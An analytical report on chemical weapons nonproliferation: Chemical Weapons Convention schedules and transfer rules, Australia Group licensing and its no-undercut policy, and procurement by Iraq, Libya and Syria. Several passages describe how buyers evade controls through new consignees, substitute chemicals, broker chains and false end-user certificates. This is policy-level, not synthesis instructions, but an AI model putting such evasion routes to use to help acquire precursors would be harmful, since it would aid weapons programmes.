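| What a site must declare | All production, except less than 100 g a year in a laboratory for research or medicine | Producing, processing or consuming more than 1 kg of a specially marked part A chemical, 100 kg of any other part A chemical, or 1 tonne of a part B chemical | Producing more than 30 tonnes a year |
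| Routine inspection | Systematic inspection of declared facilities, with monitoring instruments on site | Sites above 10 kg, 1 tonne and 10 tonnes respectively, for up to 96 hours | Randomly selected sites above 200 tonnes, for up to 24 hours |
| Transfers to States Parties | Four purposes only, with 30 days' notice and no retransfer to a third state | No limit on quantity; governments report yearly totals | No limit on quantity; governments report yearly totals |
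| Transfers to other states | None | None since 29 April 2000, except in weak mixtures and retail goods | Only with a government end-use certificate, except for weaker mixtures and retail goods |

The Schedule 2 rules regulate customers more closely than the Schedule 3 rules do. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the Schedule 2 rules, which require a site that processes or consumes a chemical to declare it, just as a producer must. Inspectors look for diversion to weapons as well as undeclared production, and the site must give them access to its records as appropriate.

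For Schedule 3, only producers declare their sites. According to FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspections aim particularly to check that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals, and inspectors may see the records only if the inspected state agrees. The yearly limit on inspections covers a country's Schedule 3 sites and its other, unlisted chemical plants together. It is three plus 5 per cent of the sites the country has declared in the two categories, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore expect at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 at most 20.

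### Sending a listed chemical abroad

Before exporting a Schedule 1 chemical, a state must check that the recipient is a State Party and that the purpose is research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. This list excludes ordinary industry and farming, which Article II generally permits. The purpose must justify the quantity, and neither country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for these purposes, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Both governments must notify the OPCW's Technical Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment. The recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state. Within 90 days of the end of the year, each government declares the chemical, quantity, recipient and purpose of every transfer it sent or received.

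These steps come from the treaty's rules on Schedule 1, reproduced in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The rules contain one exception, for saxitoxin, a poison found in shellfish. Governments sending five milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes need only notify the Secretariat by the time of the transfer. The States Parties added this exception in 1999, two years after the treaty entered into force, so they were willing to adjust the rules where a month's notice made little sense.

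The central rule for Schedule 2 chemicals is that States Parties may import and export them only among themselves. For the first three years after the treaty entered into force, a State Party could sell them to a state outside the treaty that supplied an end-use certificate, but since 29 April 2000 such sales have been prohibited.

The OPCW's *Implementation of Restrictions on Transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2000) exempts from this ban products containing 1 per cent or less of a part A chemical or 10 per cent or less of a part B chemical, as well as goods packaged for retail sale or individual use. The States Parties agreed these exemptions so that the ban would not stop trade in consumer goods or in products containing the chemicals as impurities. The exemptions lift only the ban on trade with states outside the treaty, so a State Party that knowingly sold an exempt mixture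 to a weapons programme would still breach the never-assist clause.

A state may export Schedule 3 chemicals to a country outside the Convention, but it must first require a certificate stating that the recipient will use them only for permitted purposes and will not transfer them again. The certificate must also give the types and quantities of the chemicals, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. The OPCW's *End-Use Certificates for Transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 Chemicals* (1998) settled that the competent government authority of the importing state must issue the certificate, so a letter from the buyer is not enough.

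A government certificate is useful when a private buyer is trying to deceive everyone, because the buyer's own authorities have to look at the order. It is much less useful if the government runs the weapons programme, as Iraq's did. The treaty lists the certificate as just one of the measures an exporting state must take to ensure that the chemical is used only for permitted purposes. The States Parties relaxed the requirement a little in the OPCW's *Provisions on Transfers of Schedule 3 Chemicals to States Not Party* (2001), which exempts retail goods and products containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, though any state may apply a stricter rule.

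Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade rules with encouraging countries to join the Convention. This is plausible because non-members cannot buy Schedule 2 chemicals from any State Party, but they offer no evidence that separates this incentive from other reasons for joining.

### Keeping chemicals to permitted purposes at home

For trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between States Parties, the treaty relies on the importing state to carry out its duty under Article VI to ensure that chemicals on its territory are used only for permitted purposes. It requires neither an end-use certificate nor advance notice. The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* applies this duty to toxic chemicals and precursors in general, but subjects only scheduled chemicals, their facilities and certain other chemical plants to verification. A government must therefore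 prevent a company from turning chlorine into a weapon, even though the company never has to declare its chlorine under the schedules.

National law often falls short of this. The OPCW (2022) counted 139 States Parties whose laws fully included the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon in July 2022, and 130 whose laws fully included its definition of a precursor. In the remaining third or so of member states, a prosecutor or customs officer might have no clear legal basis for treating a dual-use chemical as a weapon. This is a considerable gap, because the system relies on importing states to supervise their own buyers.

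Governments' trade figures also often don't match. If Belgium reports exporting 40 tonnes of a chemical and the buyer's country reports importing 25, the missing 15 tonnes might have gone to a weapons programme. OPCW officials list more ordinary explanations, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, a mistake over units, different treatment of mixtures, and customs officers who do not know the rules. Because there are so many innocent causes, a discrepancy alone is weak evidence of diversion. To reduce the mismatches, the States Parties agreed in 2008 on definitions of "import" and "export" for these declarations, based on the physical movement of the goods and excluding transit. When a mismatch still appears, the Secretariat writes to both governments asking them to review their data.

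### Three orders for thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol, the dye solvent that van Anraat sold to Iraq, is in part B of Schedule 2. Suppose a Belgian producer gets an order from a textile printer in another State Party for the 12 tonnes the printer expects to use in a year. The treaty allows the sale. Belgium includes it in its yearly export figures, and the buyer's government includes it in its import figures.

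The printer probably also has to declare its site. Article II defines consumption as turning a chemical into another through a reaction, and processing as a physical step, such as formulation, that leaves the chemical unchanged. A printer that mixes thiodiglycol into dye paste seems to be processing it. Twelve tonnes is above both the one-tonne threshold for declaration and the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. With at least 48 hours' notice, OPCW inspectors could visit the site, read its records and take samples to check that it had no undeclared scheduled chemicals.

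A dealer who only bought the solvent and resold it would not produce, process or consume it, so his government would not have to declare his warehouse as a Schedule 2 site. His purchases and sales should still appear in the national totals, which include trade by individuals and companies, but those totals would not identify him. Van Anraat was a dealer, so this kind of declaration system would have led inspectors to factories more readily than to him.

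If the order came from a printer in Egypt, which has not joined the Convention, Belgium would have to refuse it, even if Belgian officials had visited the works and were certain that the solvent would go into dyes. The drums would not be a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, but the Schedule 2 rule would still forbid the sale. The printer could buy a finished dye paste from Belgium if thiodiglycol made up no more than 10 per cent of it.

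In the third order, the printer is again in a State Party, but it wants 120 tonnes and its machines could use only 12 tonnes a year. The Schedule 2 transfer rules do not stop this sale, because they set no limit on quantity between States Parties. If the drums left Antwerp in January, Belgium would have until the end of March the following year to report them to the OPCW.

If the printer honestly declared its expected use before the year began, an inspector might ask what the other 108 tonnes were for, but a dishonest printer would not volunteer that figure.

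The general purpose criterion covers this sale even where the transfer rules do not. The quantity does not fit the stated purpose, so the solvent may be a chemical weapon unless the printer has another explanation. For example, the printer may have bought ten years' supply at a discount, it may supply several sister factories, or a clerk may have entered the wrong quantity. Belgian officials would have to ask to find out, and Belgium's duty to keep transfers to permitted purposes gives them a reason to do so. But the treaty does not specify what they should ask or how many tonnes are too many. The Australia Group, whose precursor list is longer than the treaty's, coordinates the checks its members make before export.

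### Why the lists lag behind

On 4 March 2018, an attacker poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. OPCW experts confirmed that the poison was a toxic chemical that was not on any of the treaty's schedules. It was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury at the end of June killed one person.

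*Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (Canada Treaty Series, 2023) records how long it took to change Schedule 1. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of toxic chemicals. The OPCW's Director-General evaluated the proposal, and the Executive Council recommended it in January 2019. It would have been approved if no State Party had objected within 90 days, but one did, so the proposal went to the full Conference of the States Parties.

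Russia had proposed its own additions in November 2018. These also met an objection, and Russia submitted a modified version in September 2019 after consulting the three other governments. The Conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, in what Rautenbach and Kumar call the first changes to the Annex on Chemicals since 1997. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. That was 27 months after the Salisbury attack and several decades after these agents were invented.

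The poisoning was unlawful under the Convention despite the delay, because the agent was a toxic chemical and murder is not a permitted purpose. But until June 2020, these chemicals were not subject to the one-tonne limit, the ban on transfers to non-parties or the 30 days' notice. Some delay is probably unavoidable if nearly two hundred governments are to accept a new legal duty. A state that doubts the science behind a proposal or suspects the proposer's motives can object, which brings the proposal before every member. This protects the list's legitimacy but slows changes to it.

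Computers may widen the gap. Jogalekar (2025), in *The Sarin shortcut*, warns that software for designing drugs can also find toxic compounds outside the listed families, and that lists based on chemical structure will fall dangerously behind. His article is an opinion piece, and an attacker would still have to make a compound that a program predicts to be toxic and deliver it as a weapon. He expects only a marginal increase in the likelihood of an attack, though he thinks even that would matter. A working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers has examined AI more broadly and published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March 2026. Slides from the OPCW (2026) show that the group's questions included what AI makes newly possible and what would indicate misuse.

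Jogalekar wants regulators to judge chemicals by their biological effects as well as their structures. The Convention's prohibition already works this way, since it covers any chemical that harms people through its action on life processes. It would apply to a computer-designed poison as soon as somebody set out to develop it as a weapon. But until the States Parties added the new compound to the schedules, a customs officer would not find it there, and a company that made a few kilograms might not have to report it.

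## How the Australia Group licenses exports and discourages undercutting

Suppose again that a foreign textile printer that uses only 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year orders 120 tonnes from a Belgian producer. The Convention's transfer rules would not stop the sale, but Belgium belongs to the Australia Group, so the producer must first apply for a licence, and an official must decide whether the order makes sense.

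The official works from the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). They open with the words "The Government of xxx has, after careful consideration", and each government fills in its own name. Many governments thus declare the same policy separately, and national law makes it binding on exporters. An annex to the EU's Dual-Use Regulation makes the Group's lists binding there, as the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains. In the United States, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, rewrote its licensing rules to match the Guidelines after the Group adopted them in 2002.

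### What is on the lists

Thiodiglycol is the first entry on the Australia Group's *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025). The Group's *Activities* page puts the number of listed precursors at 89, but the list itself, dated 1 October 2025, has 91 entries. Forty of them carry a schedule number from the Convention. The Group marks another 25 "Not Listed" and leaves the schedule column blank for the remaining 26, presumably because they aren't scheduled either. If so, 51 of the 91 precursors lie outside the Convention's schedules. The number may have changed since, because members reported further updates to their lists in June 2026 without naming the items.

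Some of the unscheduled precursors are very common chemicals, such as sodium cyanide, which mines use to extract gold, and sodium fluoride, an ingredient of some toothpastes. The Convention's requirements to declare scheduled chemicals and report trade in them do not cover either one, but a company in a member country of the Australia Group needs a licence to export them.

In 1989, according to NTI, the Group only suggested that members control the 50 chemicals on its "warning list". In the early 1990s members agreed to control all 50. The list had grown to 63 by 2005, and a presentation on the Group's work, *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group* (2020), still put the total at only 64. At the end of February 2020 the Group added 22 precursors of Novichok agents, more than three months before the agents themselves entered the Convention's Schedule 1.

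The Group can change its lists through a simpler process than the States Parties need to change theirs. According to Brockmann, a subgroup of licensing and policy officials agrees on most changes by consensus, usually without sending them to the yearly plenary. Members have also adopted changes between meetings by treating silence before a deadline as consent. Any one of the 42 countries can still block a change, but they are more like-minded than the 193 parties to the Convention.

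Four more lists cover chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The chemical equipment list includes reactors, storage tanks, pumps and valves, which the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon generally leaves out. A member of the Group can still refuse to license their export if they meet the list's specifications.

### The printer's application

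The Guidelines apply to every export of a listed item to any country. A government may use a faster procedure for countries whose non-proliferation record it considers consistently excellent, and EU members follow their EU commitments when they trade with one another. If neither provision covers the printer's country, the Belgian official considers eight factors.

| Factor in the Guidelines | What the official might ask about the printer |
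|---|---|
| Information about weapons activity or clandestine buying by the parties | Does any intelligence connect the printer or its owners with a weapons programme? |
| The recipient state's chemical capabilities and objectives | Does its government seem to want mustard gas, and could it make any? |
| Whether the stated use is appropriate, and how much the goods could help a weapons programme | Why does a works that uses 12 tonnes want 120? |
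| The role of distributors, brokers and other intermediaries | If a dealer placed the order, can he produce an authenticated certificate that names the importer and the final user? |
| The end-user's record and competence | Has another government refused the printer, has the printer diverted goods before, and can it store the drums securely? |
| Export controls in the recipient state and any intermediary state | Could the drums leave again without a licence? |
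| Relevant treaties | Does the country belong to the Convention? |
| The risk from terrorists | Could a terrorist group get hold of the drums? |

The list of factors has grown with experience. The text that members adopted in 2002 had five, and is reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures, June 6* (2002). Members had added the factor about other countries' export controls by 2005, and those about intermediaries and terrorists by 2015. The factor about intermediaries is aimed at dealers such as van Anraat.

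None of the factors has a set weight or threshold. An order for ten times what the buyer can use is a bad sign, but no rule requires the official to refuse the license. The official may also consider matters that the Guidelines do not mention.

A government should refuse the licence if somebody intends the goods for a chemical or biological weapons programme or for terrorism, or if "a significant risk of diversion exists". The second ground will probably decide the printer's order, because Belgium is unlikely to have proof of what the buyer intends but may well have good reason to think that 108 tonnes of surplus solvent could end up somewhere else.

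Under the Guidelines, a member of the Group should refuse an export even when it knows only that the risk is significant. If the never-assist clause covers only help that a state gives knowingly or through willful blindness, the Guidelines are stricter than the treaty on this point, although only the treaty is binding.

The instruction to refuse an export applies only if the exporting government itself judges that one of the grounds exists. The decision remains its "sole and sovereign judgment", and no other member can overrule it. After its June 2026 plenary, the Australia Group (2026) repeated that members determine proliferation risks for themselves. Two governments acting in good faith could therefore reach different decisions about the same printer.

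Suppose the printer says it also buys for nine sister factories, and Belgian diplomats visit some of them and find working presses. Before authorising the sale, Belgium should still satisfy itself that the printer does not intend to re-export the goods, or that the recipient government would control any re-export under the same Guidelines. If it can establish neither, it should obtain an assurance that nobody will pass the goods to a third country without Belgium's consent. If some of the sister factories are abroad and the printer's country has weak export controls, Belgium can rely only on that assurance.

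Belgium could then license the whole order, refuse it, or attach conditions, which the Guidelines expressly allow. It might approve 12 tonnes now and ask for evidence of use before approving more. But the Guidelines do not require anyone to check the drums after delivery, so Belgium would depend on the printer's word, its own diplomats and spies, and whatever OPCW inspectors happen to find at the works.

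### Goods outside the lists

A determined buyer can try to order things that need no licence, such as an ordinary pump, so that no official sees the order.

The catch-all control deals with part of this problem. An exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods if the government tells it that they may be intended for chemical or biological weapons activities. If the exporter is aware that the goods are intended for such activities, it must notify the government, which decides whether to require a licence. The control therefore depends on government intelligence or an honest exporter. An exporter that only suspects such a use has no duty to notify under this wording, though national law can be stricter. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* describes the duty as covering exporters who "suspect" a weapons use, which is broader than the Guidelines.

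In June 2002 the Group became the first export control group to put a catch-all in its public guidelines. Most members already had such controls, an American official told Brugger (2002) in *Australia Group Concludes New Chem-Bio Control Measures*, so the new text mainly required the others to adopt them. At first the commitment applied only to members, but by 2015 the catch-all had moved into the main body of the Guidelines, which governments outside the Group can also adopt.

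Many governments also use catch-all controls while a technology is too new to define. Brockmann writes that these governments often prefer to combine the controls with advice to companies and researchers, rather than rush to add an item they only partly understand to a control list.

Two further rules stop exporters from hiding listed goods inside something larger, and the first covers components. An unlisted machine comes under the Guidelines if it contains a listed component that is its principal element and that the buyer could feasibly remove or use for something else. Officials weigh the component's quantity, its value and the know-how involved to decide whether it is the principal element. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) repeats this rule at the top, so an exporter who reads only the list will still find it.

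The other rule covers whole plants, because an exporter could build a customer a factory largely out of pipes, tanks and instruments that don't individually need a licence. The Australia Group's members agreed that the sale of a whole plant should not defeat the Guidelines if the plant was designed to make a chemical or biological agent or a listed precursor. The rule applies to plants "on any scale", including pilot plants. Because it depends on what the plant was designed for, it seems not to cover a multipurpose chemical works that could later be converted.

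A broker can arrange a sale between two foreign companies without the goods entering his own country, where customs officers might have stopped them. Members agreed in 2004 to consider this problem, according to the booklet by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls, and they amended the Guidelines in 2012. The resulting provision is among the least demanding in the text. Members "should have in place or establish" measures to act against illicit brokering of listed items, and will "make every effort" to apply them within their legal systems.

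The Guidelines also cover knowledge. Since 2002, a company may need a licence to send controlled technology abroad by telephone, fax or email, even if it ships no goods.

### What the no-undercut policy requires

Suppose Belgium does not believe the story about the sister factories and refuses the licence. Belgium reports this refusal, called a denial, to the other members. The printer then sends the same order to a producer in Canada, which also belongs to the Group.

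Under the no-undercut policy, Canada must consult Belgium before licensing an export "essentially identical" to the one Belgium denied. A chemical export is essentially identical if the chemical is the same, and an equipment export is if the dual-use equipment has the same or similar specifications and performance. The definition ends with "being sold to the same consignee", meaning the person or body to whom the exporter sends the goods.

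That last condition is most sensibly read as requiring the same consignee in both cases. Grammatically, it could apply to equipment alone, but then a single denial of thiodiglycol to one printer would oblige every member to consult Belgium before selling thiodiglycol to anyone, which no government can have meant. The definition does not mention quantity, so Canada would have to consult Belgium even if the printer now asked for only 12 tonnes.

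The duty is narrower than some summaries suggest. The Arms Control Association and Brugger both describe a pledge about exports that another member has refused to a specific country. Under the actual wording, Belgium's denial applies only to one printer, not to the factory across the street.

Canada must consult Belgium, but it may still grant the licence if it finds Belgium's reasons poor, because the Guidelines leave the decision to each government's sovereign judgment. If Canada had to refuse, Belgium would have a veto over Canadian trade, even if Belgium was wrong or was protecting a competing producer.

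The duty to consult ends when a denial expires or the government that issued it rescinds it. The published text does not specify how long a denial lasts and refers only to the Group's "agreed procedures", which are not public. The policy also excludes denials under national catch-all controls. If Belgium blocks the export of an unlisted pump because its intelligence service has warned about the buyer, Canada may let a Canadian firm sell the same pump without contacting Belgium. Members encourage one another to share information about catch-all denials, but they have not promised to consult.

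Because of that exclusion, the no-undercut policy does not stop governments from undercutting one another when they rely on catch-all controls for new technology that they cannot yet agree to list.

The Australia Group's no-undercut policy most likely began as an internal practice in 1993 or earlier and became a published rule in 2002. In June 1993, members announced "a clearer understanding of procedures" for ensuring that all of them would respect one member's denial of a listed item, according to a press release in the Romanian agency's booklet. The word "clearer" implies that they already had some understanding. Writers often date the policy to June 2002 because members adopted the present wording in Paris on 6 June that year, and the 2015 Guidelines repeat it unchanged. But the 2002 press release presents the Guidelines and the catch-all as new measures and does not mention undercutting.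 The Group, which SIPRI called "previously the loosest" of the supplier groups, was writing down much else at the time.

The 1993 announcement referred to respecting denials, which sounds stronger than consulting about them. It is unclear whether members weakened the rule before 2002 or had meant consultation all along.

### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

A simple game shows why suppliers might need such a rule. The numbers are an illustration and do not estimate any real trade.

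Suppose that Belgium and Canada both know that a buyer wants a precursor for a weapon. Each government can deny the licence or allow the sale. If only one country sells, it earns 10. If both sell, the buyer splits the order and each earns 5. If either or both sell, each country loses 8 in security, because the weapon endangers both regardless of who supplied the precursor. In the table, Belgium's result comes first.

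| | Canada denies | Canada sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Belgium denies** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **Belgium sells** | 2, −8 | −3, −3 |

If Canada denies, Belgium gets 0 by denying and 2 by selling, which is 10 in earnings less 8 in security. If Canada sells, Belgium suffers the security loss either way, and gets −8 by denying and −3 by selling. Selling is better for Belgium in both cases (in game theory terms, it "dominates" denying), and the same is true for Canada. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sell and get −3, although both would have got 0 if they had refused.

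Countries undercut each other because the seller keeps all the earnings but shares the danger with everyone else. If a sale reduced the seller's own security by more than the 10 it earned, neither country would sell to a buyer the other had refused.

Now suppose that undercutting a partner's denial carries a penalty, perhaps because the partner complains, trusts the seller less and shares less intelligence in future. If the penalty is more than 2, the best reply to a denial is to refuse the buyer too. With a penalty of 4, for example, Canada would get −2 by undercutting Belgium and 0 by refusing as well.

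Denying is still not the best reply to a sale. If Belgium sells, Canada undercuts nobody by selling too, and its payoff of −3 is still better than the −8 it would get by denying. The game therefore has two equilibria, both deny or both sell, where neither country would do better by changing its choice alone. Discouraging undercutting makes it possible for both to hold back, but does not guarantee that they will.

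Each government's choice then depends largely on what it expects the other to do. If they decide at the same moment and undercutting lowers a government's payoff by 4, Belgium does better by denying only if it thinks Canada is more than five-sevenths (about 71 per cent) likely to deny. A government that is only fairly confident its partner will deny would therefore sell.

A reported denial removes that uncertainty. If Belgium decides first, refuses and tells Canada, then Canada gets 0 if it refuses and −2 if it sells, so it refuses. Belgium can predict this. It expects 0 if it refuses and −3 if it sells and Canada follows, so it has a reason to go first and make its refusal known. Without the report, Canada might undercut Belgium unknowingly, and the penalty for undercutting could not affect its decision.

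Under this model, the consequences of undercutting may be too weak to deter a government. The Guidelines set no penalty, so a government could decide that a large enough order is worth an uncomfortable meeting with another member. GAO's *Nonproliferation*, a 2002 report by the US Congress's auditors, notes that the supplier groups are voluntary and cannot enforce their members' commitments. It cites Russia, which had exported nuclear fuel to India in clear violation of its commitments to another supplier group.

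The model also assumes that both governments know what the buyer is doing, but the second often won't. Canada may think the printer is an ordinary customer until Belgium explains its refusal. If that explanation persuades Canada that the sale would reduce its security by 12 rather than 8, its net payoff from selling alone would be −2, and it would refuse even without a penalty. Denial notices may do more good by informing governments than by embarrassing them, since most presumably don't want to supply a chemical weapons programme just to sell some solvent.

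### Three ways round the rule

The simplest way to evade the no-undercut policy is to change the consignee. After Belgium's denial, the printer's owner registers a trading company and orders through it from Canada. Because the consignee is different, Canada has no duty to consult, even though the chemical is the same. The licensing factors partly make up for this. Under them, officials consider whether any government has previously denied a transfer to the *end-user*, and look for a certificate naming the end-user where an intermediary is involved. A Canadian official who discovers that the drums are going on to the same works should treat Belgium's denial as a warning, although the policy does not strictly apply. If the owner also invents an end-user, the only warning signs are that the company has no history and the order is very large.

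A buyer could also change the item slightly. Renaming a chemical does not work, because the Australia Group controls all forms with the same structural formula, whatever an exporter calls them. But a buyer can avoid triggering consultation by ordering a different chemical. Potassium cyanide and sodium cyanide have separate entries on the list, so a denial of one creates no duty to consult about the other. Canada would still need to license the second chemical and consider the buyer's record, but it would not have to consult anyone. The rule is wider for equipment, where "similar" specifications are enough. If a reactor is modified so much that it is no longer on the list, however, the no-undercut policy does not apply, and only the catch-all can stop the sale.

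The buyer can also go to a supplier in a country outside the Group, which receives no denial notices and has not promised to consult anyone. That country may still have good controls. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, binds every state to maintain effective export controls, and Brockmann reports that most states that have introduced controls since then use some version of the Group's lists. The Arms Control Association noted in 2021 that Russia and China controlled some but not all of the listed items.

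Governments outside the Group can formally declare that they will follow the Guidelines and lists. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025, according to the Australia Group. These "adherents" take on the licensing factors and the catch-all, but the part of the Guidelines containing the no-undercut policy applies only to members. An official in Kazakhstan could therefore apply every factor without learning that a member such as Belgium had already denied the buyer a license.

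In this game, an outside supplier weakens the members' incentive to refuse a sale. Suppose that a third country will sell regardless of what Belgium and Canada do. Both then lose 8 in security even if they refuse. If Belgium denies, Canada gets −8 by denying too, and −3 by selling alongside the outsider and sharing the earnings. The penalty for undercutting would now have to exceed 5 to restrain Canada, where 2 was enough before. This calculation is a little too pessimistic, because it treats the outsider's goods as equal to Canada's in purity, quantity and speed of delivery. Where they are not, a refusal still delays the buyer or raises the price.

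The Group can do little about non-members except appeal to them. At their June 2026 plenary, members called on all countries to put strict controls on exports of chloropicrin, a choking agent that Russian forces have allegedly used in Ukraine. Chloropicrin also has a civilian use as a fumigant, according to DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry. It is in Schedule 3 of the Convention but not on the Group's precursor list, which covers ingredients for chemical weapons rather than finished agents.

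### How often governments refuse

Denials are apparently rare. The 2020 presentation says most countries have "a very low export license denial rate", but gives no figure. The Australia Group says its members refuse licenses only when they have a well-founded concern about diversion, and in 2005 it already described the measures as affecting sales to a small number of countries.

The closest public count of the Australia Group's denial notices comes from a 2002 GAO study, but its figure of 951 is the total for four supplier groups, which together also cover missiles, nuclear goods and conventional arms. A denial rate can't be calculated from this figure without the number of applications.

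A low refusal rate would be hard to interpret even if the Group published it. Nearly all trade in these chemicals may be innocent, which is likely enough for dye solvents and cyanide. Companies may drop doubtful orders before they apply, in which case the controls are working but the statistics don't include those orders. Or officials may be approving sales they should refuse.

To judge how well the no-undercut policy works, outsiders would need to know how many consultations follow a denial, how often the second government allows the sale anyway, and how many refused buyers come back under another name. Members keep this information strictly confidential, as Brockmann explains. They have good reasons, since a published denial would reveal to a weapons programme which of its front companies had been discovered, and might ruin an honest firm that one official had misjudged. But because of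 the secrecy, nobody outside the member governments can check whether undercutting is rare. Boese, in *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak*, reported the auditors' view that the impact of all four export control regimes was difficult to measure.

According to the Acronym Institute's summary, GAO found that some members of the groups did not share complete and timely information about their licensing decisions. If notice of a denial arrives late, a licensing officer in another country may already have approved the sale. GAO recommended clear standards for reporting denials and an automated system for sharing information within the Australia Group.

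It also recommended that members share more information about the sensitive exports they had approved. This would expose a government that licensed carelessly, which denial notices cannot do. But it could also prompt more sales, because in the two-supplier game, a government that learns of its partner's sale does best to sell as well.

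## What precursor controls did and did not stop in Iraq, Libya and Syria

Iraq set up a large chemical weapons programme in 1981, soon after its war with Iran began. It could not make the processing equipment or precursors at home, so it bought them abroad under the name of the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. Suppliers had some reason to believe this story, according to the United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006), because Iraq's farms needed pesticides and a pesticide factory used much the same technology, equipment and raw materials as a chemical weapons plant.

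There were no international controls on dual-use chemicals at this point. Iraqi officials signed contracts directly with foreign firms, which normally arranged the shipping as well. UNMOVIC, the last UN commission to inspect Iraq for banned weapons, described this trade in *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005). Inspectors had pieced it together from contracts, bank accounts, packaging and interviews. The paper counts more than 200 foreign suppliers of major items for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990, including government agencies, companies and individual brokers. Some knew what Iraq was doing and others did not. About 95 per cent of the chemical programme's precursors came from abroad, and foreign contractors designed most of its plants, though not as dedicated weapons plants.

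UNMOVIC deliberately left the names of supplier countries and companies out of its longer history, *Iraq's Procurement Activities*. Governments had handed over their most sensitive records only once they were satisfied that the inspectors would keep them secret. These histories therefore show how much Iraq depended on foreign suppliers, but not which countries they came from.

Few programmes are more vulnerable to supplier controls than one that imports nearly all its ingredients. If the controls did little against Iraq in the 1980s, they would probably do less against a country with its own chemical industry.

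### How Iraq adapted after 1984

Western governments began to require export licences in 1984, and by the late 1980s Iraq was short of precursors and production equipment. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq acknowledged the controls had significantly affected its programmes. Export controls stopped the biological programme from buying fermentation equipment for a dedicated weapons plant, but the programme then took most of its equipment from Iraqi facilities that had bought it earlier for legitimate purposes.

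Iraq moved much of its buying to countries that had no controls or had not fully applied them. It also concealed its role by using brokers with offices in third countries, where they obtained end-user certificates. A foreign trading company would buy the goods from the manufacturer for a broker, freight firms would move them in stages to one of Iraq's neighbours, and an Iraqi shipping company would collect them there. Iraq also bought more of some goods than it needed in case they became harder to get, and UNMOVIC adds that it tried to buy foreign companies to acquire their technology.

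Iraq obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors through these chains of brokers. In one case, it used a false end-user certificate to buy several hundred tonnes of a key precursor from a foreign supplier. The certificate named an acceptable user, and apparently nobody found out that this was not the real one. UNMOVIC says the extra intermediaries and bank accounts significantly raised the final cost, but it gives no prices.

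After 1988 Iraq also began several projects to replace its suppliers by making critical precursors from its own oil, sulphur and phosphate rock, but the 1991 Gulf War interrupted them. It later declared that it had produced 60 tonnes of crucial precursors for the nerve agent VX and acquired about 650 tonnes of others. A country that can carry out the later steps of production itself only needs to import chemicals from the earlier steps, which tend to have more civilian uses and more sellers.

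Iraq also declared how much poison it loaded into bombs, shells and warheads each year. By the United Nations' figures, the total fell from about 310 tonnes in 1984 to about 115 in 1985, the year after the first controls. It then rose to roughly 1,170 tonnes in 1987 and was about 920 in 1988. The new licences may have contributed to the drop in 1985, but a single low year could have many causes. The two highest totals came after the Australia Group had been meeting for about two years, while van Anraat was supplying Iraq with thiodiglycol.

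These figures show that Iraq could expand its chemical arsenal several times over during the war despite the shortages, though it might have filled even more weapons without them. Inspectors could not fully verify the totals because Iraq said it had destroyed the records. But they supervised the destruction of more than 3,000 tonnes of leftover precursors between 1991 and 1994, so the programme had not run out of them.

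### The factory at Rabta

Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli, in the 1980s and called it a pharmaceutical factory. Brockmann writes that a network of Western suppliers made the plant possible. The most important was Imhausen-Chemie, a West German company.

A government that licenses only precursors can do very little about a sale of this kind. Libya was buying designs, vessels, pipes, instruments and the help of engineers who could assemble the equipment. Most had ordinary uses, several firms could each supply a part, and none would have appeared on a list of chemicals. Equipment also lasts longer than a shipment of precursors, and nobody can take back what the engineers have taught. A weapons programme that uses up a drum of solvent has to order another, which gives officials a second chance to refuse, but a finished plant can run for years if its owner can find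 ingredients.

The affair came to light mainly through intelligence and press reports, when the plant was already largely complete. In 1990 a West German court sentenced the former head of Imhausen to five years in prison, which may have deterred other firms, but the factory remained.

Brockmann credits the exposure of Rabta with significantly strengthening export controls. UNMOVIC reports that Australia Group members first required licences for dual-use chemical equipment and related technology in the same period, the later 1980s. The Group's current rule on whole plants is aimed at sales like Imhausen's, but it would be hard to apply if the buyer split the order among a dozen firms in several countries, because each government would see only pipes or only pumps.

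### British goods in Syria's programme

The clearest official account of Western goods reaching Syria's chemical weapons programme covers sales made before Britain controlled the chemicals. In July 2014 the British Foreign Secretary, William Hague, told Parliament what a search of government files had found (*Statement on the Historical Role of UK Companies*). British firms had sold Syria several hundred tonnes of dimethyl phosphite in 1983 and again in 1985. In 1986 they sold it several hundred tonnes of trimethyl phosphite and, through a third country, a smaller quantity of hydrogen fluoride. All three chemicals have civilian uses, but the government judged that Syria had likely used them to make nerve agents.

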